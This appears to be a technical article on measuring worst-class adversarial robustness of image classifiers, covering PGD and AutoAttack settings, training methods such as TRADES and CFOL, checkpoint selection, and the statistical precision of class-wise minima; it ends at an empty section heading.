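# Measuring worst-class adversarial robustness: attack settings, early stopping and tuning on test data

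## What is worst-class adversarial robustness, and which choices produce the reported figure?

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to give correct answers when someone has deliberately altered its inputs to cause mistakes. Most research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Worst-class adversarial robustness is the share of pictures the network labels correctly under attack in the class where that share is lowest.

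According to *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026), most published evaluations give a single number for all classes together. An average can hide a class with almost no protection. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (Pethick, Chrysos and Cevher, 2023) gives the example of a street-sign recogniser with 99% average accuracy that might never label a stop sign correctly.

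### Attacks

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an image whose true class is $y$. An adversarial example for $x$ is a valid image $x'$ with

$$f(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The bound $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius. The subscript $\infty$ means that $\epsilon$ limits the largest change to any single pixel value. The usual radius is 8/255 for pixel values between 0 and 1, so an attacker may change every colour value in the image at once, each by up to 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

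Finding $x'$ is a search problem, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for projected gradient descent (PGD) as the general way to solve it. PGD uses the network's loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer for the true class gets worse. Writing $\theta$ for the network's weights, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta; x^t, y)\right).$$

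The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. PGD moves each value in that direction by a fixed attack step size $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ brings any value that has moved outside the radius back within it. The search usually starts from a random point within the radius and runs for a set number of steps, which is 20 for PGD-20.

Robust accuracy is the share of examples that the network still classifies correctly after such a search. Examples it misclassifies without an attack also count as failures. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attack correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images and 45.8% under PGD-20.

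A network is robust on an image only if no adversarial example exists within the radius. A failed search does not prove this, so robust accuracy measured with PGD is an upper bound on the true value. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates to PGD with a poor fixed step size or an unsuitable loss, and designed AutoAttack so that evaluators do not have to choose these settings. AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that halve the step size when progress stalls, each with a different loss. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, and Square Attack uses no gradients, only up to 5,000 queries to the network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack has become a common final test because its settings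 are the same for every model.

### Training against attacks

Standard adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta; x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, the training program runs a short PGD attack on each batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. The objective is an average that counts all training images equally, so it can improve when the model gets better on trucks but worse on cats.

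TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, changes the loss. Its starting point is a decomposition of the error under attack into two parts: the natural error on unaltered images, and the boundary error on images that the network classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attack to push them across. The training objective has one term for each:

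$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ L(\theta; x, y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x) \,\|\, f_\theta(x')\big) \right].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the network's predicted probabilities differ between the clean and the perturbed image, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this difference relative to accuracy on clean images. This too is an average over all classes.

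### From the average to the weakest class

Write $R_k$ for the robust accuracy on class $k$ alone, the class-wise robust accuracy. When every class has the same number of test images, average robust accuracy is the plain mean of the $R_k$. Worst-class robust accuracy is their minimum:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_k R_k.$$

The minimum is taken after robust accuracy is measured for each class, so the worst class can differ between models. A training method may improve robust accuracy on cats enough that deer become the worst class. Comparing worst-class figures then means comparing cats in one model with deer in the other.

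A less extreme measure is the mean over the weakest 20% of classes, which is the two lowest on CIFAR-10 and the twenty lowest on CIFAR-100. Other studies use different cutoffs. For example, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the worst 10% of classes on CIFAR-100 because the single worst class scores very low and has only 100 test images.

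Pethick and colleagues measured all three quantities for standard adversarial training under PGD-20 at radius 8/255. STL-10, in the last row, is a dataset of larger photographs with only 5,000 training images.

| Dataset | Average robust accuracy | Mean of weakest 20% of classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.4% | 24.0% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.2% | 6.5% | 0% |
| STL-10 | 36.9% | 9.0% | 5.9% |

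On CIFAR-10, the two weakest classes have similar accuracy under attack, 23.5% and 24.5%, so the low minimum is not due to a single outlier class. The 0% on CIFAR-100 means that the network classified no test image of at least one class correctly under attack. Even without an attack, that network's lowest class accuracy was only 6%. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from a single training run. Over three runs with different random seeds, the worst class averaged 20.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points.

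Other groups found gaps of similar size. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) reports 46% average accuracy and 23% worst-class accuracy for a TRADES model on CIFAR-10, also under PGD-20. *Trade-off Between Accuracy, Robustness, and Fairness of Deep Classifiers* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues) compares ordinary and adversarial training of a ResNet56 on CIFAR-10. On unaltered images, the worst class was 6.6 points below the average of 92.8% after ordinary training and 27.9 points below the average of 79.8% after adversarial training. Under attack, the adversarially trained network scored 47.8% on average, 65.8% on its best class and 16.3% on its worst.

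The comparison by Benz and colleagues suggests that adversarial training causes the uneven accuracy across classes. Pethick and colleagues disagree in part. They attacked networks that had gone through ordinary training only, also found very uneven class accuracies, and concluded that the unevenness comes from the dataset. Shah and colleagues lean towards the same view, having found that "cat" was the weakest class in 76% of the 17 CIFAR-10 models they examined. However, their scores are certified lower bounds on the perturbation needed to change an answer, under a different measure of distance, rather than accuracies under attack. All 17 models had also gone through some form of robust training, so their agreement cannot show whether the data or the training is responsible. The attack on ordinarily trained networks is better evidence, but adversarial training could still make an existing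 unevenness worse on clean images.

Groups can also be subpopulations within a class, such as cats photographed at night, and the lowest accuracy across them is called worst-group accuracy. Pethick and colleagues distinguish between labelled and latent (unlabelled) groups. A training method can reweight labelled groups much as it would reweight classes, but the problem is considerably harder when the groups are latent. Classes avoid this difficulty because every labelled dataset already records them, which helps explain why robustness research has concentrated on them.

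### Two methods that train for the weakest class

Class focused online learning (CFOL), the method of Pethick and colleagues, replaces the average in the training objective with the worst class and pursues it by changing how often each class turns up in training. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 draws each class about a tenth of the time. CFOL keeps a weight $w_y$ for every class and draws class $y$ with probability

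$$p_y = \frac{\gamma}{k} + (1-\gamma)\,\frac{e^{w_y}}{\sum_j e^{w_j}},$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. It then picks a random image of that class, perturbs it with PGD and updates the network on the result. If the network misclassified the perturbed image, the weight of that class rises by $\eta / p_y$; otherwise the weights stay as they are. (The printed pseudocode has a minus sign at this point, which would favour easy classes, but the proof and the learned class frequencies both require a plus.) Dividing by $p_y$ corrects for the fact that the program checks rarely drawn classes less often. The constant $\eta$ is the class-weight step size, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ in most of the experiments, and has nothing to do with the attack step size. The mixing parameter $\gamma$ is 1/2 by default, so half of the draws stay uniform and no CIFAR-10 class falls below 5% of them. In the main CIFAR-10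 comparison CFOL raised the worst class from 23.5% to 32.0%, while the average slipped from 51.4% to 50.1%.

*CFA* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces class-wise calibrated fair adversarial training (CFA), which adjusts the training attack for each class and leaves the class frequencies unchanged. Its first component gives class $k$ its own radius, $\epsilon_k = (\lambda_1 + t_k)\,\epsilon$, where $t_k$ is the class's robust accuracy on the training data in the previous epoch (one pass through the training images). With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$, a class at 30% trains against a radius of 6.4/255 and a class at 80% against 10.4/255. Hard classes thus face a weaker attack, because Wei and colleagues had found that strong training attacks greatly reduce these classes' clean accuracy and add little robustness. For TRADES, a second component scales $\beta$ in the same way, which gives clean accuracy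 relatively more weight for hard classes. The third component changes weight averaging, a common technique in which the final network is a running average of the weights at successive checkpoints, the saved states of the network during training. CFA includes a checkpoint in the average only if its worst-class robust accuracy on a small held-out set reaches 20%. Adding all three components to TRADES raised worst-class robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.7% to 26.5%. Plain weight averaging without CFA already reached 24.2%, so about half of the gain comes from a technique that treats all classes alike. At test time every class faces the same radius of 8/255.

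### The path to one reported figure

The 23.5% that Pethick and colleagues report for standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 depends on a series of choices, starting with how the data are used. CIFAR-10 comes with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The training images are used to fit the network's weights, and the test images should be used only to compute the final figure. Any choice between alternatives, such as which checkpoint to keep, requires a third set of labelled images, called the held-out or validation set, which is used neither to fit the weights nor in the final test. Researchers must also choose the size and make-up of this set. A class-balanced held-out set has equally many images of each class even when the training data do not. Pethick and colleagues note that it is common practice to pick the checkpoint on the test set, and that for this experiment they used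 a held-out set to avoid overfitting to the test images.

The model was a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, and was trained against PGD with 7 steps, an attack step size of 2/255 and a radius of 8/255. Training ran for 200 epochs, and the learning rate changed at epochs 100 and 150.

A run of that length leaves up to 200 checkpoints to choose from. Late in training, robust accuracy can fall on new images while it still rises on the training images, which is called robust overfitting. Researchers therefore often keep an earlier checkpoint, a practice called early stopping. Choosing that checkpoint requires a selection criterion, a figure for ranking the checkpoints. Pethick and colleagues used average robust accuracy on the held-out set, although the quantity of interest was worst-class robust accuracy.

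Hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, also have to be chosen by some criterion. For standard adversarial training, the team used values from earlier work. For CFOL and two competing methods, they tried several values of each method's own parameter, including four class-weight step sizes for CFOL, and kept the value with the best worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They therefore tuned CFOL for worst-class accuracy before reporting its 32.0%, but did not do the same for standard adversarial training, which scored 23.5%. In describing the search, they do not say which CIFAR-10 images they used to compare the values.

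The evaluation attack is PGD with 20 steps, a step size of 1/255 and the same radius as in training. Running it on the test set gives ten class-wise robust accuracies, each computed from 1,000 images. Worst-class robust accuracy is the smallest of the ten. Here it is 23.5%, because the model classified 235 images of that class correctly under attack.

Wei and colleagues made several of these choices differently for the same method and dataset. They trained a slightly different network, a PreActResNet-18, also for 200 epochs. They kept the checkpoint with the highest sum of average and worst-class robust accuracy, evaluated it with AutoAttack and averaged five runs. They reported a worst-class robust accuracy of 20.1% for standard adversarial training. Nobody can attribute the 3.4-point difference between the two figures to any one of these choices.

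## How precise is a worst-class accuracy?

Each class-wise robust accuracy is estimated from a limited number of test images, so another sample from the same class would give a somewhat different figure. Taking the lowest of several classes, or the best of several checkpoints, adds further errors.

### The sampling error of one class

Suppose a fixed network has a true robust accuracy $p$ on cats, meaning the share it would classify correctly under attack among all cat pictures that might have entered the test set. On a random sample of $n$ cats, the measured accuracy varies around $p$ with a standard error of

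$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

This is the binomial standard error, which also applies to the share of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. In about 95% of samples, the measured accuracy is within two standard errors of the true accuracy. At a true accuracy of 25%, the formula gives the following values.

| Test images in the class | Standard error | Range of about 95% of measured accuracies |
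|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (CIFAR-10) | 1.4 points | 22.3% to 27.7% |
| 100 (CIFAR-100) | 4.3 points | 16.5% to 33.5% |
| 10 | 14 points | 0% to 50% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 10,000 test images, so their average accuracies are about equally precise. The precision of a worst-class accuracy, however, depends only on the number of test images in that class. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) gives a general bound with the same dependence, taken from earlier work on groups without adversarial attacks. The bound limits the gap between measured and true loss for every group at once, and for each group it shrinks with the square root of that group's sample size.

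On CIFAR-100, a worst-class accuracy of 4% means that the network got four of the class's 100 test images right. Pethick and colleagues report that CFOL raised the worst class from 0% to 4%. The exact 95% interval is 1.1% to 9.9% for four correct images and 0% to 3.6% for none. If two networks had the same true accuracy on a class and got four images right between them, one of the two would get all four about 12% of the time. In *DAFA*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduce distance-aware fair adversarial training, which gives hard classes more weight and a larger training radius, taking both mostly from similar classes. It raised the worst class on CIFAR-100 from 1.3% to 2.3%, a gain of one image.

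### The lowest of several classes

The minimum of several noisy accuracies is too low on average. Take two classes with the same true accuracy $p$ and measured accuracies $a$ and $b$, each with an independent, roughly normal error of standard error $s$. The smaller of two numbers is their mean minus half the distance between them:

$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

The mean is correct on average. The distance is never negative, and its expected value is $2s/\sqrt{\pi}$, so

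$$\mathbb{E}[\min(a,b)] = p - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx p - 0.56\,s.$$

With 1,000 images per class and 25% accuracy, the bias is about 0.8 points. It grows to 1.0 standard errors for four equally hard classes and 1.5 for ten. It is close to zero when one class is much harder than the rest, because that class has the lowest measured accuracy in almost every sample.

CIFAR-10 is often close to this last case. Over the three runs of standard adversarial training that Pethick and colleagues made with different seeds, the weakest class averaged 20.7% and the weakest two together averaged 25.4%, so the second-weakest averaged about 30%. With a gap of about nine points, this bias should be small. In the main run, however, the two weakest classes were almost tied, at 23.5% and 24.5%. On CIFAR-100 the bias can be large relative to the measured accuracy. If twenty classes all had a true accuracy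 of 6.5%, the lowest measured accuracy among them would average about 2.3%.

Noise also tends to widen the gap between the best and worst class by raising the highest figure and lowering the lowest. Ten classes that each had 1,000 images and a true accuracy of 50% would show a gap of about 5 points on average. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) proved that many common measures of performance gaps between groups are statistically biased. On a real dataset without attacks, differences between groups that were significant under the usual measures were no longer significant after they corrected for the bias. Sampling noise cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where standard adversarial training scored 74% on its best class and 23% on its worst.

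Chance can explain more when the groups are small. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested a classifier of film reviews, again without attacks, treating each reviewer's roughly 25 reviews as a group. The average accuracy was 63.2%, and the lowest among 560 test reviewers was 15.0%. If the classifier's true accuracy were 63.2% for every reviewer, the lowest measured accuracy would still be about 33% by chance. For such reasons, *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for measuring performance on subgroups, attaches a confidence interval to every result and lets users set a minimum group size.

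### The best of several candidates

The opposite error arises when a researcher scores many candidates and keeps the highest score. If 20 equally good checkpoints are each scored on their own independent sample of images, the highest score exceeds the true accuracy by 1.9 standard errors on average, which is 2.6 points for a class with 1,000 images and 25% accuracy. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and reaches 3.8 points for 200.

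Both biases occur when a model is selected by worst-class accuracy. Suppose each of the 20 candidates has two equally hard classes with a true accuracy of 25%, and all other classes are much easier. A candidate picked at random has a measured worst-class accuracy of 24.2% on average, because of the bias in the minimum. The candidate with the highest measured worst-class accuracy scores 26.3%. The selected model would therefore appear about 2 points better than an unselected one, even though all candidates are equally good.

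A hyperparameter search by Pethick and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They tried five values for the parameter of labelled conditional value at risk (LCVaR), a competing method that also puts more weight on hard classes.

| LCVaR parameter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class robust accuracy | 15.9% | 12.5% | 18.9% | 24.4% | 17.6% |

They kept 0.8. That may be the best setting, but the figures go up and down without a clear trend, and chance differences between training runs could produce jumps of this size. A second run at 0.8 would probably score below 24.4%.

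The figure of 2.6 points is an upper limit for selection among equally good checkpoints, because researchers normally score all checkpoints on the same images. If the sample happens to contain unusually easy cats, every checkpoint scores higher and their order stays the same. Only images on which the checkpoints disagree can make one look better than another. For two equally accurate checkpoints, let $d$ be the share of images that exactly one of them classifies correctly. The correlation between their scores is then

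$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}.$$

If all pairs of checkpoints have this correlation, the expected excess of the best score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. If each pair disagrees on 10% of images and accuracy is 25%, $\rho$ is 0.73 and the excess falls from 2.6 to 1.3 points.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured such agreement for models without attacks. Among 66 models tested on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, while independent errors would have given 62%. The study also trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with random hyperparameters and saved ten checkpoints of each. The 1,235 checkpoints with at least 50% accuracy were again far more similar than they would be with independent errors.

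For $k$ candidates fixed before anyone looks at the test results, the standard upper bound on the error is on the order of $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. Mania and colleagues proved that similarity between models lowers this bound, but their models were fairly accurate. Checkpoints may agree less on a hard class under attack, where a network gets only a quarter of images right. The error can also be larger when earlier test results guide later choices, which is a form of leakage from the test set.

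### Images, seeds and checkpoints

A measured worst-class accuracy varies for three reasons:

- **The sample of images.** Some samples contain easier cats than others.
- **The random seed.** It sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, so two runs of the same method produce different networks.
- **Real change between checkpoints.** Training keeps altering the weights, and the true accuracy on cats can rise or fall from one epoch to the next.

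A researcher comparing training methods can honestly exploit only the real change between checkpoints, because a stopping rule can become part of the method and anyone can apply it in a new run. A high score due to easy images disappears on new images. One due to a lucky seed may be real for that network, but it is weak evidence of what the method will produce next time.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, separated the first two sources for ordinary training without attacks. Jordan trained the same small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs, and some seeds exceeded 95%. To see whether these seeds gave better networks, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only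 0.02 points better than average on the second.

The same paper gives a formula for the real variation between seeds. For each image $i$, let $v_i$ be the variance across runs of whether the network gets the image wrong. If errors on different images are independent, accuracy on $n$ images has a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i v_i$. Any variance beyond that points to real differences between the networks:

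$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{accuracy across runs}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\right).$$

For the 64-epoch runs, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.033 points. After 4 epochs it was 0.52 points, close to the observed 0.56. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) repeated the analysis on a much faster training procedure, with 10,000 runs per setting. The real variance was at most a fifth of the test-set variance, even though training lasted no more than 20 epochs. The paper concludes that the real variance is more closely linked to how fast training converges than to how long it lasts.

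These results concern average accuracy on clean images. Worst-class accuracy under attack looks very different in the CIFAR-10 runs by Pethick and colleagues. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over three seeds.

| Method | Average robust accuracy | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.6% ± 0.3 | 20.7% ± 2.5 |
| CFOL | 50.1% ± 0.1 | 30.8% ± 5.2 |

Jordan's reasoning helps to interpret the last column. If errors are independent, the standard deviation is largest when all images in a class are equally hard, and it then equals the binomial standard error. This maximum is 1.3 points for standard adversarial training and 1.5 for CFOL. The observed standard deviations are about 2 and 3.5 times as large, respectively. Three runs estimate a standard deviation only roughly, but independent errors would produce a spread this large about 2% of the time for standard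 adversarial training and less than once in 100,000 times for CFOL.

The networks therefore probably differ in how well they classify their weakest class, while their average accuracy hardly varies. One likely reason is that training runs differ in how they trade off accuracy between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. Pethick and colleagues also chose the checkpoint by average accuracy, which may add to the spread because class-wise accuracy fluctuates between epochs.

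The gain from CFOL in these runs is 10.2 points. A standard 95% confidence interval, based on three runs per method, is from just below zero to about 21 points. CFOL also improved the worst class on other datasets, for example from 5.9% to 12.3% on STL-10, so it probably works, but the size of its effect on CIFAR-10 is very uncertain. The effect of its mixing parameter $\gamma$ is also uncertain. Values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 gave worst-class accuracies of 27.2% ± 3.3, 29.7% ± 1.4 and 30.8% ± 5.2. This order fits the theory that more focus on hard classes helps, but the differences are within the spread between runs.

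Averaging the weakest 20% of classes, a common way to get a steadier figure, did not reliably help here. The standard deviation of that average was 4.3 points for standard adversarial training, higher than for the single worst class, and 4.0 points for CFOL.

Because class-wise accuracy varies more than average accuracy, Lee and colleagues averaged over 15 networks per method, taken from the last five epochs of each of three training runs with different seeds. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 21.3% ± 1.2 on the worst class and DAFA 30.5% ± 1.0. This gain is many times the spread, which makes it much better supported than the single-image gain on CIFAR-100. Still, all 15 networks are tested on the same 1,000 images per class, so averaging cannot remove the error from sampling those images.

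Evaluators who average over networks should also state whether they averaged each network's worst-class accuracy, or averaged each class's accuracy over the networks and then took the lowest. The first figure is never higher than the second, and it is lower whenever the worst class differs between networks.

### Confidence intervals for the minimum

For a worst-class accuracy of 23.5% on 1,000 images, the ordinary 95% interval is 20.9% to 26.1%. This interval would be correct if the evaluator had chosen the class in advance. Here the evaluator chose the class because it scored lowest, and a different class might have scored lowest on another sample.

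A simple remedy is to make the intervals for the ten classes wide enough that they all contain their true values with 95% probability. The Bonferroni method does this by giving each interval a 99.5% confidence level, which means 2.8 standard errors on either side instead of 2. If all ten intervals contain their true values, the true minimum lies between the lowest lower end and the lowest upper end. For the main run of standard adversarial training, this range is about 19.7% to 27.3%.

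Such intervals can also show which classes might be the worst. *Ranking with Confidence* (2026) uses simultaneous intervals to find the range of possible ranks for each item in a list. By this method, a class could be the worst unless another class's whole interval lies below its own. The classes at 23.5% and 24.5% both remain candidates. *Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025), from research on social networks, addresses the question more directly, using simultaneous intervals for the difference between each group and the lowest of the others.

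Many researchers would instead use the bootstrap, which imitates new test sets by resampling the existing one. For each class, a program draws 1,000 images with replacement from the 1,000 available. It then recomputes the ten class accuracies and records the lowest. After several thousand repetitions of the whole procedure, the middle 95% of the recorded values form the interval. This requires no new attacks, because the recomputed accuracies depend only on which images survived the original attack.

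The bootstrap works poorly when classes are tied or nearly tied. Resampling adds more noise to accuracies that are already noisy, so the resampled minima tend to fall below the measured minimum, which is itself too low on average. *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) tested the bootstrap on the equivalent problem for the largest of several probabilities. In small and moderate simulated samples, bootstrap intervals contained the true value less often than their stated confidence level. The paper's alternative method had coverage at or slightly above that level.

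Another option is to pick the worst class on one half of the images and measure its accuracy on the other half. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), which studies the effects of treatments on groups, explains that fresh data is needed because an estimate used to make a choice is no longer a fair measure of the result. The second half gives an unbiased accuracy for the chosen class. That class may not be the true worst, so on average this figure is at or above the true minimum, while the ordinary minimum is at or below it. Computing both gives a rough idea of how much selection matters. The split estimate is less precise, since using 500 images per class raises the standard error from 1.4 to 1.9 points.

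*Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) tries to avoid this problem by using the same data to pick an extreme group and to estimate it. Its exact interval requires the true values for the other groups, which are unknown, so practical versions are approximate. Near-ties also limit the precision of any method. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) proves, for the related problem of identifying the best candidate, that intervals cannot be shorter than a certain length when the top two are nearly equal, and that this minimum length shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

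### Comparing two models

When two models face the same test images, a paired comparison is usually much more precise than comparing two separate intervals. Suppose model A classifies 250 of 1,000 cats correctly under attack and model B 280. Treated as independent, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 2.0 points and could easily be chance. Now suppose the evaluator checks the images one by one and finds 65 that only B gets right and 35 that only A gets right. Writing $b$ and $c$ for these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

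$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

which is 1.0 point. The difference is now three standard errors. The 900 images on which the models agree carry no information about which is better, and pairing removes the noise they would otherwise add.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same case for tests of language models. It divides the total noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which arises when a model answers the same question differently. Pairing reduces the data noise. PGD creates a kind of prediction noise in robustness tests because it starts from a random point, so a second run may break an image that survived the first.

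If the models have different worst classes, such as cats for A and deer for B, their worst-class accuracies come from different images, which cannot be paired. The evaluator can still use the bootstrap by drawing the same images for both models in each resample, finding each model's lowest class accuracy again, and recording the difference. This keeps the benefit of pairing whenever both models have the same worst class and lets the worst class change between resamples, but it does not solve the problem with near-ties.

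The evaluator can also run a stricter test that does not depend on the bootstrap. Before looking at the test set, the evaluator uses held-out data to pick a class on which A is weak, say cats. If B's accuracy on every class is higher than A's accuracy on cats, then B's minimum must be higher than A's minimum. The evaluator checks this with ten one-sided tests, one for each of B's classes. B passes only if all ten succeed, so the evaluator does not need to correct for the number of tests.

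These comparisons concern two particular networks. To claim that one training method is better than another, researchers must also train several networks with each method, because a second pair of seeds could reverse the result. In the CFOL runs on CIFAR-10, the worst-class accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.2 points between seeds, compared with a binomial standard error of 1.5 points. A larger test set would have reduced only the binomial error.

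## How do the attack's step size and strength change the worst-class figure?

PGD gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound gets looser as PGD gets worse at finding adversarial examples. The error varies by class, so an attack that slightly overstates average robust accuracy can overstate worst-class robust accuracy by several times as much.

### Step size and reach

PGD moves each pixel value by $\alpha$ at every step, so $T$ steps can move it by at most $T\alpha$. This distance is the attack's reach. With a radius of 8/255, a random start can put a pixel value anywhere within 8 levels of its original value. Crossing from one edge of this range to the other takes 16 levels, or two radii.

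Suppose the gradient for a pixel value keeps the same sign throughout the search. The best place for that value is then the edge of its range, and the share of pixel values that get there is

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T\alpha}{2\epsilon}\right).$$

Twenty steps of 0.1/255 move only one pixel value in eight to the edge of its allowed range. The others stay close to their random starting points, so the attack tests the model against little more than random noise.

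A step that is too large causes a different failure. If $\alpha$ is at least $2\epsilon$, every step moves each pixel value to one edge of its allowed range, because the projection cuts off any excess. The attack then visits only the corners of the allowed region, where every pixel value has changed by exactly 8 levels. This does no harm if the loss is nearly linear, since the highest loss is then at a corner. If the loss curves, the strongest perturbation may lie between the corners. For example, the loss might peak when a pixel value is 3 levels above the original. At the lower edge the gradient points up, so a step of 16 levels moves the value to the upper edge, where the gradient points down and the next step moves it back. Steps of one level would bring the value to within one level of the peak.

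The training attack of Pethick and colleagues takes 7 steps of 2/255, which can move a pixel value by 1.75 times the perturbation radius in total. Their test attack takes 20 steps of 1/255, which can move it by 2.5 times the radius. If the start is random and the gradient signs stay constant, the training attack brings 87.5% of pixel values to the edge of the allowed range in the gradient's direction, and the test attack brings all of them there. In the test attack, a pixel value that starts at the opposite edge can take two steps in the wrong direction and still reach the correct one.

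The test step size, one eighth of the radius, is also close to the best fixed step size in a published sweep. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack used in AutoAttack, compared PGD with step sizes from $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/75$ on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each attack ran for 150 steps from ten random starts, and the best of the ten runs was used. A step size of $\epsilon/10$ did best on average. But the best step size depends on the number of steps. At $\epsilon/75$, 150 steps can just cross the allowed range, while 20 steps cover about a quarter of a radius.

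Auto-PGD, the version of PGD inside AutoAttack, adjusts its step size during the search. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) explains that Auto-PGD starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$, which lets it explore distant parts of the region. At set points, it checks what share of recent steps raised the loss and halves the step size if that share is below a threshold, typically 75%. These checks become more frequent as the search goes on. A momentum term also carries part of the previous movement into the next step. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with PGD at several fixed step sizes and found that fixed-step PGD soon stopped improving, while Auto-PGD continued to find higher losses.

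Both comparisons report robust accuracy over all classes together. The best step size for cats could differ from the best one on average, for example if the loss around cat images is more strongly curved. Finding out would require a sweep of step sizes with separate figures for each class.

### Steps, restarts and the loss

When reach is sufficient, extra steps help less than one might expect. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) ran many attacks on the same network:

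| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,000 | 1 | 56.15% |
| GAMA-PGD | 100 | 1 | 51.40% |
| AutoAttack | 100 | 20 | 50.88% |

GAMA-PGD lowered accuracy much further with a tenth of the steps. The study also ran 50-step PGD from 1,000 random starts, but accuracy still levelled off above the AutoAttack figure.

A restart repeats the attack's search from a new random point, and an image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. This helps when a search gets stuck in a poor region that another start might avoid. In *Fast Is Better than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) attacked several ImageNet networks with one start and with ten. The extra starts lowered one network's accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%, but lowered that of another, which they had trained with a different method, from 28.17% to 27.08%. The benefit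 of restarts therefore depends on the network, so the same number can be enough for one training method and too few for another.

What GAMA-PGD changes is the loss. Ordinary PGD raises the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the true class. An attack succeeds only when some wrong class overtakes the true one, which means that the margin

$$m = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

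falls below zero, where $z_i$ is the network's score for class $i$. An attack can lower $p_y$ by spreading probability over several wrong classes without any of them taking the lead. A loss based on the margin concentrates the search on a single rival.

*Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) gives figures for this effect on CIFAR-100. A network with standard adversarial training scored 28.90% against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 25.77% against Auto-PGD with a targeted margin loss. Both attacks set the step size by the same automatic rule, but the second aims at particular wrong classes, so the 3.1-point difference reflects both the new loss and the choice of targets.

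Some evidence suggests that an attack stronger than AutoAttack would lower the accuracy of ordinary adversarially trained networks only slightly. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* added another strong attack, which targets each wrong class separately, and robust accuracy fell by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.02 points is two images. Even if both were cats, accuracy on the 1,000 cat images would fall by only 0.2 points. By contrast, a 5-point fall in the average is 500 images, and the average does not show which classes they come from.

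### PGD against AutoAttack, class by class

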